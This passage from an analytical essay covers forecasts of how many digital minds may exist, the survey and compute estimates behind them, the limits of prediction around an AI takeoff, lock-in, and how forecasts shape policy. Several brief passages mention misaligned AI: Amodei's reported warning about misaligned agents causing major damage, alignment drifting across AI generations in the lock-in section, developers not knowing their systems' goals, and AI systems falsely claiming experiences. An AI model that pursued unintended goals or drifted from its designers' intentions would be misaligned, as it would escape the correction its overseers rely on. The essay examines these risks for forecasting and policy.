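Shiller also estimates how many digital minds the world's chips could run. He multiplies the total computing power of AI chips by the share that runs digital minds, then divides by the computing power each mind needs. All three numbers are very uncertain:

- His scenarios for the total in 2050 run from about 10^23 to 3 × 10^27 operations a second.
- The share could be anywhere from 0.001% to 10%, though he thinks 0.1% or less is most plausible.
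- A mind might need 10^15 operations a second, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain, or only 1.4 × 10^12, enough for Llama-2 7B, a small language model, to process 100 tokens a second.

Together, these ranges mean that anywhere from about 1,000 to 222 trillion minds could be running at once in 2050. With moderate chip growth, a share of 0.01% and minds the size of the small language model, the number is 44 million in 2030 and 2.3 billion in 2050. This is close to the demand estimate, but that is weak evidence because a share of 0.1% is just as defensible and gives 23 billion in 2050.

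Most digital minds would not run all the time. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, so chips that could run 2.3 billion minds at once could support about 65 billion friends. He therefore expects people's tastes, needs and social attitudes to limit the number of digital minds more than computing power does.

Electricity is a tighter limit if minds need as much computing power as a human brain. Shiller calculates that 1% of the world's electricity could power about 10^23 operations a second on current chips, enough for 100 million brain-sized minds or about 70 billion minds the size of the small language model. He does not expect power to remain the main limit, because chips are becoming about 40% more energy-efficient each year and 1% of the world's electricity costs less than $100 billion.

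### Why the average is so much higher than the median

An unlikely scenario can dominate an average, as in Shiller's 2050 forecast for virtual employees, which are AI systems that hold lasting jobs in organisations. Their median number is zero, their average is 1.26 billion and the 97.5th percentile is 9.9 billion. The median is zero because he thinks companies will more likely than not automate office work with specialised tools that have no lasting goals or personality. For example, a 70% chance of no virtual employees and a 30% chance of 4.2 billion would produce the same median and average.

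Social AI systems, such as friends, tutors and game characters, serve individual people, so their number depends on how many people there are and how much time they have. Systems used for research, office work and large simulations have no such limit. Shiller's median total therefore consists mostly of social systems, while simulated people and replacements for office workers contribute most to the average.

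The difference grows if the count also reflects activity. Shiller assumes that a virtual researcher would experience ten years of work in each calendar year. After weighting by active hours and by his score for the five traits, one virtual researcher counts as 116 virtual friends. A small chance of a billion researchers could therefore add more to the expected weighted count than a near certainty of several billion friends.

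Multiplying uncertain numbers also pulls the average away from the median. Suppose a forecaster estimates the number of digital minds by multiplying four factors: potential customers, the share who buy, the number of systems per buyer and the share of systems that qualify as digital minds. Each factor is uncertain threefold, which here means about a 68% chance that the true value lies between a third of the best guess and three times it. If the errors are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the total is

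σ = √4 × ln 3 ≈ 2.20

The 95% range extends by a factor of e^(1.96σ), or about 74, on either side of the median. The mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, or about 11 times. If the median is a billion digital minds, the range runs from about 13 million to 74 billion and the mean is about 11 billion.

Shiller's totals have a similar shape from 2035 on, with averages 9 to 10 times the median and upper ends 68 to 79 times the median. The resemblance is partly coincidence, since his model has more inputs and uses different distributions.

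The example assumes that the errors are independent, which is optimistic. If people turn out to like digital companions, more people will buy them, each buyer will own more, and companies will make more products seem like persons. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, the 95% range would widen from a factor of 74 either way to a factor of about 900.

### Adding an uncertain takeoff

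Shiller thinks forecasters can probably extend current trends to 2030 "without too much doubt", but he considers later dates increasingly uncertain. He accepts that general AI could put a "radical kink" in his projections, and he doesn't try to model that effect. He argues that his 2030 estimates might be reasonably reliable even if general AI arrives by 2027, because companies would not deploy it everywhere at once and would still depend on supply chains and infrastructure.

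That argument works better for hardware than for software. The supply estimate assumes that each mind needs a fixed amount of computing power, but better software could reduce it. One of Caviola and Saad's respondents cited an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If that rate applied to running digital minds and lasted a decade, the same chips could run about 59,000 times as many digital minds. A software-only intelligence explosion could produce the same gain much sooner, without any new chip factories.

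Shiller's hardware scenarios may also be too low. In his most optimistic scenario, computing power grows about 80-fold between 2025 and 2030. If the world's stock of AI chips kept doubling every seven months, as it has since 2022, it would grow about 380-fold in five years. That trend may well break as chipmakers run short of power and money, but Shiller describes his scenarios as lower bounds because they leave out any acceleration caused by AI.

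The worked example can account for takeoff by adding a fifth factor for efficiency gains, with thirtyfold uncertainty. That uncertainty is modest, since growth exponents of 0 and 0.5 give software levels that differ 27-fold after one year.

| | Four factors | With an uncertain takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the logarithm | 2.20 | 4.05 |
| 95% range, either side of the median | 74 times | 2,800 times |
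| Average divided by median | 11 | 3,600 |
| Chance that the true number exceeds the average | 14% | 2% |
| Share of the average that comes from the highest 2.5% of outcomes | 59% | 98% |

With a median of a billion digital minds, the 95% range runs from about 360,000 to 2.8 trillion. The average is 3.6 trillion, which is above that range, so a forecaster who reports the average gives a number with only a 2% chance of being reached.

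Better market research would do little to narrow this range. Even if the forecaster knew the other four factors exactly, the range would still extend about 790-fold in either direction. Knowing only the takeoff factor would narrow it to 74-fold.

Physical limits would change the average far more than the median. If chips and energy could never support more than 1,000 times the median number of minds, the median would stay the same, but the average would fall from 3,600 to about 80 times the median. When takeoff is uncertain, estimates of the average therefore depend mostly on where the forecaster thinks the limit lies. Anyone who gives great weight to the worst outcomes should study that limit closely, even though it barely affects the most typical scenarios.

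### What the surveyed experts expected

Caviola and Saad recruited their 67 respondents through digital minds research groups, academic networks and AI policy organisations. The sample included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 experts in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Most reported some link to communities that take digital minds seriously, such as effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

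The typical respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will ever create one. The gap reflects the possibility of bans, deliberate restraint and catastrophes that stop technological progress. The median estimate of the chance that a digital mind would exist by a given year was 4.5% for 2025, 20% for 2030, 40% for 2040, 50% for 2050 and 65% for 2100.

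These answers imply that, if no digital mind exists yet, the chance of the first one arriving in a given year falls from about 3.5% before 2030 to 2.8% in the 2030s, 1.8% in the 2040s and 0.7% after 2050. Some respondents explained that AI would either advance rapidly soon or take much longer than people expect. Many based their forecasts for digital minds on their forecasts for AI, so their answers may already be out of date.

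The forecasts also varied widely between groups. For 2040, the median was about 50% among both digital minds researchers and AI experts, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, too few to support a firm conclusion, but the overall median of 40% depends on whom Caviola and Saad invited. However, a larger survey of 582 AI researchers, which Caviola helped to run, gave medians of 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. That suggests the sample did not distort the dates much, although the larger survey did not limit its question to systems with about as much welfare capacity as a human.

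Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Respondents then estimated how long after its creation the total welfare capacity of digital minds would match that of various numbers of people.

| Number of people matched | Median answer | Average, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
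| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

The averages are high because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries or millennia. The medians imply that total welfare capacity would grow 1,000-fold in the second year, then about tenfold a year until the fifth, and about fourfold a year after that. Even the slowest of these rates is far above the 12% a year in Shiller's median forecast for 2035 to 2050.

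Spare computing power is the main reason to expect such a fast start. Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained the first digital mind could use the same chips to run many copies. Chan and colleagues think OpenAI could generate 10 trillion tokens a day. If the first digital mind were a language model like those OpenAI already runs, and each copy generated 100 tokens a second, which is Shiller's benchmark, the company could run about 1.2 million minds at once on the first day.

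*Digital Minds*, by Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, quotes the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who argue that copying could make the population grow exponentially or faster until it meets other constraints. But once all the spare chips were in use, the population could grow only as fast as people or AI systems built more chips or made the software more efficient. The survey's medians fit this pattern of a sudden start followed by slower growth.

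One respondent calculated that a trillion digital minds the size of a human brain would need 10^27 operations a second, and thought that much effective computing power could well be available when the first digital mind arrived. In Shiller's moderate scenario, all the world's AI chips would provide only about a fortieth of that in 2040. A threefold yearly improvement in software could close the gap in about three and a half years, but only if the world used every AI chip to run digital minds. Lack of demand, government limits or energy shortages could slow growth in the number of digital minds well before then.

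The timing of the first digital mind affects how much spare computing power there will be. In a post about the survey, Caviola and Saad warn that a moratorium now could delay digital minds until there is much more computing power and the stakes are higher. But the survey's growth forecasts, shown in the table, cover only arrivals by 2040, which the typical respondent thought had at most a 40% chance of happening. One respondent pointed out that if the first digital mind arrives by 2040, digital minds are presumably easy to create, which is itself a reason to expect fast growth.

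Respondents gave a median probability of 27.5% that the first digital mind would arrive before AI that matches people at almost all economically valuable work. If they are right, digital minds would probably begin to spread during or after a takeoff in AI capabilities, when forecasts of chips and software would be least reliable.

The survey and Shiller's report differ on what digital minds would do. The typical respondent expected only 10% of digital minds to have a social function ten years after the first one, though about a third of respondents expected a majority to. The typical respondent's forecast is closer to Shiller's average, in which virtual workers and simulated people dominate, than to his median.

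### Which systems count

Takeoff speed doesn't affect which systems are digital minds. Mogensen and colleagues point out that some theories of consciousness rule out digital minds, for example because they hold that only living things can be conscious. If one of these theories is right, the number of digital minds with subjective experience will stay at zero no matter how many chips the world builds.

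People who think digital minds are possible often argue from gradual replacement. If a surgeon replaced a person's brain cells one at a time with electronic parts that did the same job, the person would go on thinking and talking as before, so it would be odd if their experience faded away. Critics reply that the parts might be unable to do the same job, because what a living cell does may depend on its biology. The survey's respondents gave a median probability of 88% that brain simulations could have subjective experience and 70% that machine-learning systems could, even though they thought machine learning was the most likely source of the first digital mind.

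Saad puts the probability that digital minds are possible at about 60%. A forecaster who agrees with him should put at least a 40% chance on there being no digital minds, and learning more about takeoff would not change that.

Uncertainty about which systems are conscious also affects counts of systems that already exist. Mogensen and colleagues cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested in 2023 that it might be reasonable to assign a 5–10% probability to the language models of the time being conscious. The number of digital minds may already be in the millions if such models are conscious, and may be zero if they are not. Better forecasts of AI progress would not help determine which is right.

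Asking AI systems whether they have experiences would not settle how many digital minds exist. The survey's median answers were that 14% of social AI systems without experiences would consistently claim to have them, and that 11.5% of digital minds would consistently deny having them. If there were a billion social AI systems without experiences and 10 million digital minds, 140 million systems would falsely claim to have experiences, while at most about 9 million would truthfully claim to have them. At least 94% of the claims would therefore be false.

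Forecasts also depend on which minds are considered significant enough to count. Caviola and Saad asked only about digital minds with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human. They note in their post that a great many simpler minds might exist just long enough to finish a task, and that together these could hold most of the welfare capacity. A forecast that excludes such minds could therefore miss most of the total welfare capacity, even if it is accurate about the minds it counts.

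### Counting copies

A program can run as thousands of identical copies, and one copy can serve many people in turn. A user might also copy an AI system halfway through a conversation and let the two versions develop separately. Shiller counts one digital mind for each role or relationship, from the user's point of view. If one model on one group of chips acts as a virtual friend to each of a hundred people, he counts a hundred digital minds.

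Other counting rules give very different numbers. In February 2025, ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users. If it had been a digital mind and each user had spent six hours a week with it, Shiller's rule would have counted 400 million minds. Counting only conversations in progress at a given moment would have given an average of about 14 million, and counting each underlying model as a single mind would have given a handful.

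The count depends on the unit chosen, even when the amount of computation is fixed. At Shiller's benchmark, 10 trillion tokens a day make up 1.2 million minds. The same number of tokens is enough for Chan and colleagues' 20 million AI researchers, because each researcher is allotted far fewer tokens a day. Both figures are converted from token counts and do not measure how many minds exist.

Caviola and Saad did not give respondents a rule for counting individuals because they could not find a suitable one and thought most answers would not depend on it much. Some respondents disagreed about what the individuals might be. One thought it plausible that current language models have small amounts of experience scattered across many separate moments, so the total might already be large without any system resembling a person. Another imagined all the copies of Claude in a data centre sharing a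 single experience.

Measuring total welfare capacity avoids counting individuals, but it requires comparing one mind's capacity with another's. Mogensen and colleagues note that electronic hardware is so much faster than brain tissue that a digital mind might fit the experience of many lifetimes into a few hours. Most respondents doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity would contribute much in the first ten years, and their median estimate of these minds' share of total welfare was 10%. Caviola and Saad disagree and expect the share to be more than half. If one digital mind in a thousand had 10,000 times a human's welfare capacity and the rest had human capacity, those few minds would hold about 91% of the total.

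## What can still be forecast during fast change

Forecasts of AI workers and digital minds become much less certain when a takeoff could begin before the forecast date. Some writers argue that nobody can foresee what would follow a takeoff. If they are right, even a range from thousands to trillions of digital minds gives a false impression of knowledge.

### Vinge's wall across the future

The best-known argument for this view is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. He expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Unlike a singularity in a growth law, it does not require any quantity to become infinite.

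Vinge reasoned from an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests each change on living animals, which takes generations. People can simulate the results of an action in their heads before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open up a gap just as large, and would create still more intelligent machines in less time. Rules drawn from human history would then no longer apply.

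Vernor Vinge encountered the problem of reasoning about agents smarter than oneself when he was writing fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on this problem, quotes his account of submitting a story about an intelligence greater than a person's. The editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like a person's that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a different kind. A dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. Hanson's brain emulations are superhuman only in the weak sense, which is partly why he could apply ordinary economics to them. Vinge thought the best guesses about the period after the Singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

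People often confuse his argument with two others that also use the word "singularity". In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky separated the three and listed a core claim and a strong claim for each.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology builds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
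| Event horizon | Minds smarter than people will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind could predict a superhuman one, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can raise intelligence further, which creates a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, and intelligence surges far beyond the human level before it meets physical limits |

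The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts the strong event-horizon claim by making any prediction at all, and the strong intelligence-explosion claim by expecting the old pace to continue. Extrapolating smooth curves has also failed before. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal extraction in 1904 and later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*).

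Vinge combined two of the schools. He based his dates on the steady trend in computer hardware and argued that no one could predict much beyond them. The dates may well turn out right, since some forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar argument in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026. He gave a chance of about 60% that an advanced AI system will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and 30% by the end of 2027. He wrote that this would take the world into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". Yet he still expects companies with many computers and few employees to take a growing share of the economy and trade more and more with one another, while slow physical processes, such as drug trials, hold other things back. He gives no dates or amounts for these trends, so he seems to think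 the details are much harder to foresee than the general direction.

Vinge also retreated from the strongest reading of his claim. In an email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he reduced it to two points: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technology kept advancing, and progress would then be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He added that this did not restrict what the world would look like afterwards. Of the scenarios he ranked, he thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely, followed by no Singularity because engineers never learn to manage complex software. Hanson complained that the claim now meant little more than that superhuman minds would bring big changes. The narrower claim is much easier to defend, but it allows forecasts of anything people can still understand.

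### Predicting the outcome without the steps

Predicting a result does not always require predicting the steps that lead to it. The strong event-horizon claim does have a sound point behind it, because anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The result can still be predictable. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. An amateur guessing the next move can only pick the best one they can find, so they would guess the same move for either player, but they can still predict that Kasparov will win.

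Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in a strange city. He can predict that they will arrive, even though he cannot predict any of the turns. To predict the arrival, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, drives well enough and knows the city.

*Vingean uncertainty* makes the point more exact with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. In each position, a forecaster assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The forecaster makes identical predictions for the two programs' next moves but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a good one the forecaster missed, while one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

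Takeoff models that draw each month's progress at random treat AI developers somewhat like RandomBlue. Real developers look for ways around obstacles, so a simulation that produces a run of independent setbacks may overstate how often progress stalls. A government trying to slow AI down would likewise look for ways to close loopholes.

Chess is an easy case because it has two players who agree on what counts as winning. A takeoff would involve many companies, governments and AI systems with different aims, and a forecast of the outcome depends on which of them prevail. Developers may not even know what their own AI systems are aiming for. *Vingean uncertainty* offers a partial answer. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could infer that its makers wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Likewise, a forecaster can expect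 capable AI systems with a wide range of goals to use a great deal of energy and computing power.

In the 1998 debate, Hal Finney compared people facing superhuman intelligence to insects living among humans. Butterflies know nothing of human society, but they avoid large animals, which is often the right way to treat a person. Lice and cockroaches have long lived successfully alongside people. Finney concluded that people might be able to predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour. However, his examples are all species that did well. The dodo's expectations about large animals had also been reliable, but they failed when people arrived.

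### Energy, construction and the order of events

Physical limits hold however intelligent AI becomes, and they are most useful for setting upper bounds on forecasts. Shiller estimates that 1% of the world's electricity could power 100 million minds the size of a human brain, so all of it could power 10 billion on current chips. If chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, that limit would rise to about 290 billion after ten years. A trillion brain-sized minds by then would therefore require more than three times as much electricity or faster progress in chips.

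The ceiling on operations per second is firm, but the ceiling on the number of minds is less certain because it also depends on how much computing power each mind needs.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first and chip production last. Delays are shortest for software research and longest for chip production, because companies must build new factories. During the first year or two of a fast takeoff, most new chips would come from factories that already existed or were nearly finished, so chip supply would be easier to forecast than software quality.

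Clark makes a version of the weak-link argument that he calls Amdahl's law for the economy, after a rule from computing. If a new drug takes ten years to develop and six of those years are spent on patient trials, development would still take six years even if AI did all the other work instantly. AI might shorten the trials too, but some side effects take years to appear.

Economic theory constrains forecasts less than physics does. In 1998 Hanson objected to the rapid growth Vinge predicted, arguing that society had always had more ideas than it could put into practice, so growth would still be limited by how fast society absorbs change. He also calculated that, even if computers came to dominate the economy, it would double about every two years at the growth rates of the time. The absorption argument is still important in the debate over how fast firms will adopt AI. The doubling time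 was only an extrapolation, and the world's stock of AI chips has lately grown much faster than that, although these chips are a fast-growing part of all computer hardware.

The order of events can be easier to forecast than their dates. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The middle half of his distribution spans 18 years. He also estimates two delays after such AI arrives.

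| Delay after AI can do 90% of knowledge work | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under | 75% chance it is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until AI clearly surpasses the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| Until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |

Alexander therefore expects superhuman AI to arrive before firms have finished adopting human-level AI. Both delays start on the same date, so an error in that date does not change their order. If the delays are independent, his figures imply about a 65% chance that he has the order right. A moderate correlation would raise this to about 70%, because whatever lengthened one delay would tend to lengthen the other.

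Forecasts of the order of events can still fail. Hanson expected brain emulations to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, which now looks wrong. An order that follows from the definitions, such as AI doing 20% of tasks before it does all of them, is certain but of little use for planning.

### Lock-in

A fast takeoff could eventually make the far future easier to predict by locking in some features of society. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) uses a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run form is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature can still change after lock-in, as long as the range of likely outcomes has become much smaller.

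Their main example is a dominant government, company or alliance that wants to preserve a constitution. It would train a general AI system to understand and enforce the constitution, and give that system authority over military and police AI. The institution would store copies of the system in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. It would periodically reload the original to check that the working copies had kept their goals.

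These checks matter because small errors accumulate. Clark gives the example of a method for keeping AI systems aligned with their designers' intentions that is 99.9% accurate in each generation. Its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. Comparing each new copy with the stored original, instead of with the previous copy, would stop the errors from accumulating.

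MacAskill adds that past institutions decayed partly because leaders died and new generations held different values. AI systems do not age, and their makers can choose the preferences of the next generation. Societies could also run out of new technologies to disrupt them. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always settles in one slot. Explosive technological development could bring the world to a similarly settled state "quite suddenly", after years or decades instead of centuries.

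Knowing that an outcome will be locked in does not help a forecaster predict which outcome it will be. Suppose that in each of the next 100 political eras, digital minds either have legal protection or do not. If each era is an independent coin toss, a forecaster can be about 95% confident that they will have protection in 40 to 60 of the eras. If the first toss instead decides every era, they will have protection in all 100 or in none. Lock-in therefore makes the forecast easy once the result of the first toss is known, but far harder before then.

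MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is a prediction about how much people will learn by 2100, so it doesn't help forecasters in 2026 predict which values will win. It does give them a reason to study the choices made during a takeoff more closely than those made after it.

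### Feedback and accidents in a slow takeoff

A slow takeoff gives people more chances to correct mistakes. Someone who reviews a forecast every year can do so 20 times during a 20-year takeoff, but only twice during a two-year one. Governments would gain even more because they act slowly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he notes that AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in about four years. A law that took four years to pass would apply to an industry quite different from the one its drafters studied.

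Being able to correct mistakes also makes outcomes more predictable when people agree on a goal. The friend driving Yudkowsky to the airport gets there because he can turn back after a wrong turn. If he had to choose every turn before leaving home, one road closure could make them miss the flight.

But a longer takeoff leaves more time for unrelated events to intervene. If each year brought a 3% chance of a war, financial crisis or ban that redirects AI development, the chance of at least one would be 6% over two years and 46% over 20. A 20-year takeoff would also span five American presidential elections, compared with at most one for a two-year takeoff.

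However, some shocks, such as accidents with new weapons, depend on technological progress rather than on how much time passes, so a short takeoff would squeeze them together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions arriving in rapid succession, including how to treat digital beings worthy of moral consideration. A slow takeoff therefore makes the next few years easier to forecast, but not necessarily the eventual outcome of AI development.

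### Forecasts that change what they predict

People also respond to the forecasts themselves. Fisher and Severini describe how such forecasts can be self-fulfilling, because the belief that AI will transform society creates competitive pressure to build it first. Companies that expect a decisive advantage invest more, and their investment brings the technology closer.

In 2026, prominent forecasts of danger were meant to slow AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months. He argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan called for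 outside evaluators inside AI companies, shared limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement with other governments.

If the plan works, some of the damage Amodei predicted will not happen, and his forecast will look wrong. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. An estimate of that risk is therefore partly a forecast of their decisions.

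Vinge predicted that warnings would not stop the development of superhuman AI. Even if every government were in "deadly fear" of it, he wrote, any country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. Events in the first months after Amodei's essay gave this prediction some support. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the proposal, but Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook". Amodei himself opposes a complete halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

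A forecast's influence also depends on who makes it, because people who suspect the forecaster's motives may ignore even an accurate warning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed rules for the industry. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but he does not want the industry to regulate itself.

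By December, Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, also proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a stronger one. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI instead.

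The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would have a larger effect than the six-week delay because it would apply to every round of improvement. If a round now takes three months, the wait would make it 1.7 to 2 times as long, and progress would be 40–50% slower if each round still brought the same improvement. Because each round would take at least 60 days, at most six could fit into a year, and by Ord's theorem this minimum would rule out singular growth. These conclusions hold only if every improvement has to wait and every developer obeys.

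A forecaster can sometimes allow in advance for how people will respond to a forecast. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident is 40% if governments do nothing, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough caution to lower the true chance by half a point. Publishing 40% would lower the true chance to 20%. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is about 26.7%, because 40 − 26.7/2 ≈ 26.7.

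In other cases, no single published forecast can be accurate. Suppose an event has a 40% chance if governments do nothing, and they act only on forecasts above 30%, cutting the chance to 20%. Any forecast above 30% is then too high, and any forecast of 30% or less is too low. The forecaster can still be accurate by publishing two numbers, 40% if governments do not act and 20% if they do.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

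Giving separate forecasts for separate cases is useful even when nobody is likely to react. One forecaster might predict few AI workers in 2035 because she expects a slow takeoff, and another might predict many because he expects a fast one. If each gives a forecast for both cases, they may find that they agree about everything except takeoff speed.

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because an unconditional forecast, such as a 20% chance of some event, gives an official little idea whether a particular policy would change that chance. They suggest asking how timelines would shift under different levels of investment or diplomatic strategies.

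Conditional forecasts about policies are easy to misread, because governments choose policies in response to events. Suppose half of all possible takeoffs are dangerous, and governments slow AI in 80% of the dangerous ones but only 20% of the mild ones. Slowing AI halves the chance of disaster, from 20% to 10% in a dangerous takeoff and from 2% to 1% in a mild one. Disaster happens in 8.2% of the futures in which governments slow AI, compared with 5.6% of the others. Slowing AI therefore looks harmful, although it halves the risk in both kinds of takeoff. A useful forecast has to specify both the policy and the kind of takeoff.

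Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. Only one takeoff will happen, so no one will be able to check the forecasts for the other cases.

### Scenarios

A scenario describes one possible future in detail. Sarma and colleagues compare scenarios to military planning, in which officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. Scenarios are good for finding problems that separate estimates miss, such as a law that takes two years to pass when the relevant technology takes six months to develop.

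Detail makes any particular scenario improbable. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance. Readers tend to treat a vivid scenario as a prediction anyway, as many did with *AI 2027*. Publishing several scenarios reduces that risk, but readers cannot tell whether a scenario is a leading possibility or a remote one unless it comes with a probability.

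### Mixtures of fast and slow cases

A mixture assigns a probability to each case and combines the results into one distribution. This distribution covers both cases and gives ordinary probabilities that observers can score. However, a summary of it may describe a future that nobody expects.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know what share of knowledge work AI will do in 2036. She gives a slow takeoff a 60% chance and a fast one 40%, and within each case her uncertainty follows a bell curve.

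| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share done by AI | 15% | 90% | 45% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 5 | 5 | 37 |
| Chance that the share is between 30% and 60% | 0.1% | Practically zero | 0.1% |

The average of 45% is three times the share in the slow case and half the share in the fast one. She gives less than one chance in a thousand to a share between 30% and 60%. If she published only the average and standard deviation, readers who assumed a bell curve would put that chance at 31%. A government that retrained enough workers for a 45% share would almost certainly retrain far too many or far too few.

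The median is no safer than the average. It starts at about 20%, close to the slow case. If she raised the probability of a fast takeoff from 40% to 60%, the average would move from 45% to 60%, but the median would jump to 85%, making a moderate change of mind look like a complete reversal. She should publish the two cases with their probabilities, and give the combined figures only alongside them.

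About 98% of the variance in this mixture comes from not knowing which takeoff will happen, so evidence about takeoff speed would improve the forecast far more than refining the estimates within each case.

### Updating and early indicators

Frequent updating lets forecasters use new evidence sooner. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s, and they recommend tracking several indicators in real time. If progress became ten times as fast, forecasters who had reviewed their forecasts once a year would need to do so about every five weeks to keep the same amount of progress between reviews.

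Frequent updating adds noise to a forecast. A single strong model or a revised benchmark can move a forecast that should not have changed, and officials cannot rewrite a budget every five weeks. The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later and then earlier within a year, partly because it corrected its own forecasting model. A forecaster can record new evidence monthly but advise a change of plan only when the forecast crosses a threshold set beforehand.

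Sarma and colleagues propose thresholds of this kind, which they call triggers. For example, planners would revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI systems completed multi-week software projects on their own or substantially automated more than half of AI research.

An indicator's value depends on how much more often it appears in fast takeoffs than in slow ones, or the reverse. Suppose one of these triggers would occur by the end of 2027 in 80% of fast takeoffs and 20% of slow ones. If it occurred, the forecaster above should raise her probability of a fast takeoff from 40% to 73%, and her average forecast of the share of knowledge work done by AI would rise to about 70%. If it did not occur, her probability should fall to 14% and her average forecast to about 26%. An indicator that is equally likely in both cases should not change her forecast, even if it is dramatic news.

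Even a good indicator can come too late, as a growth curve might. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator. AI companies are best placed to track it, but each has reason to keep its figures private while its competitors do. Sarma and colleagues suggest companies agree now on common measurements, in a form they could share with governments later.
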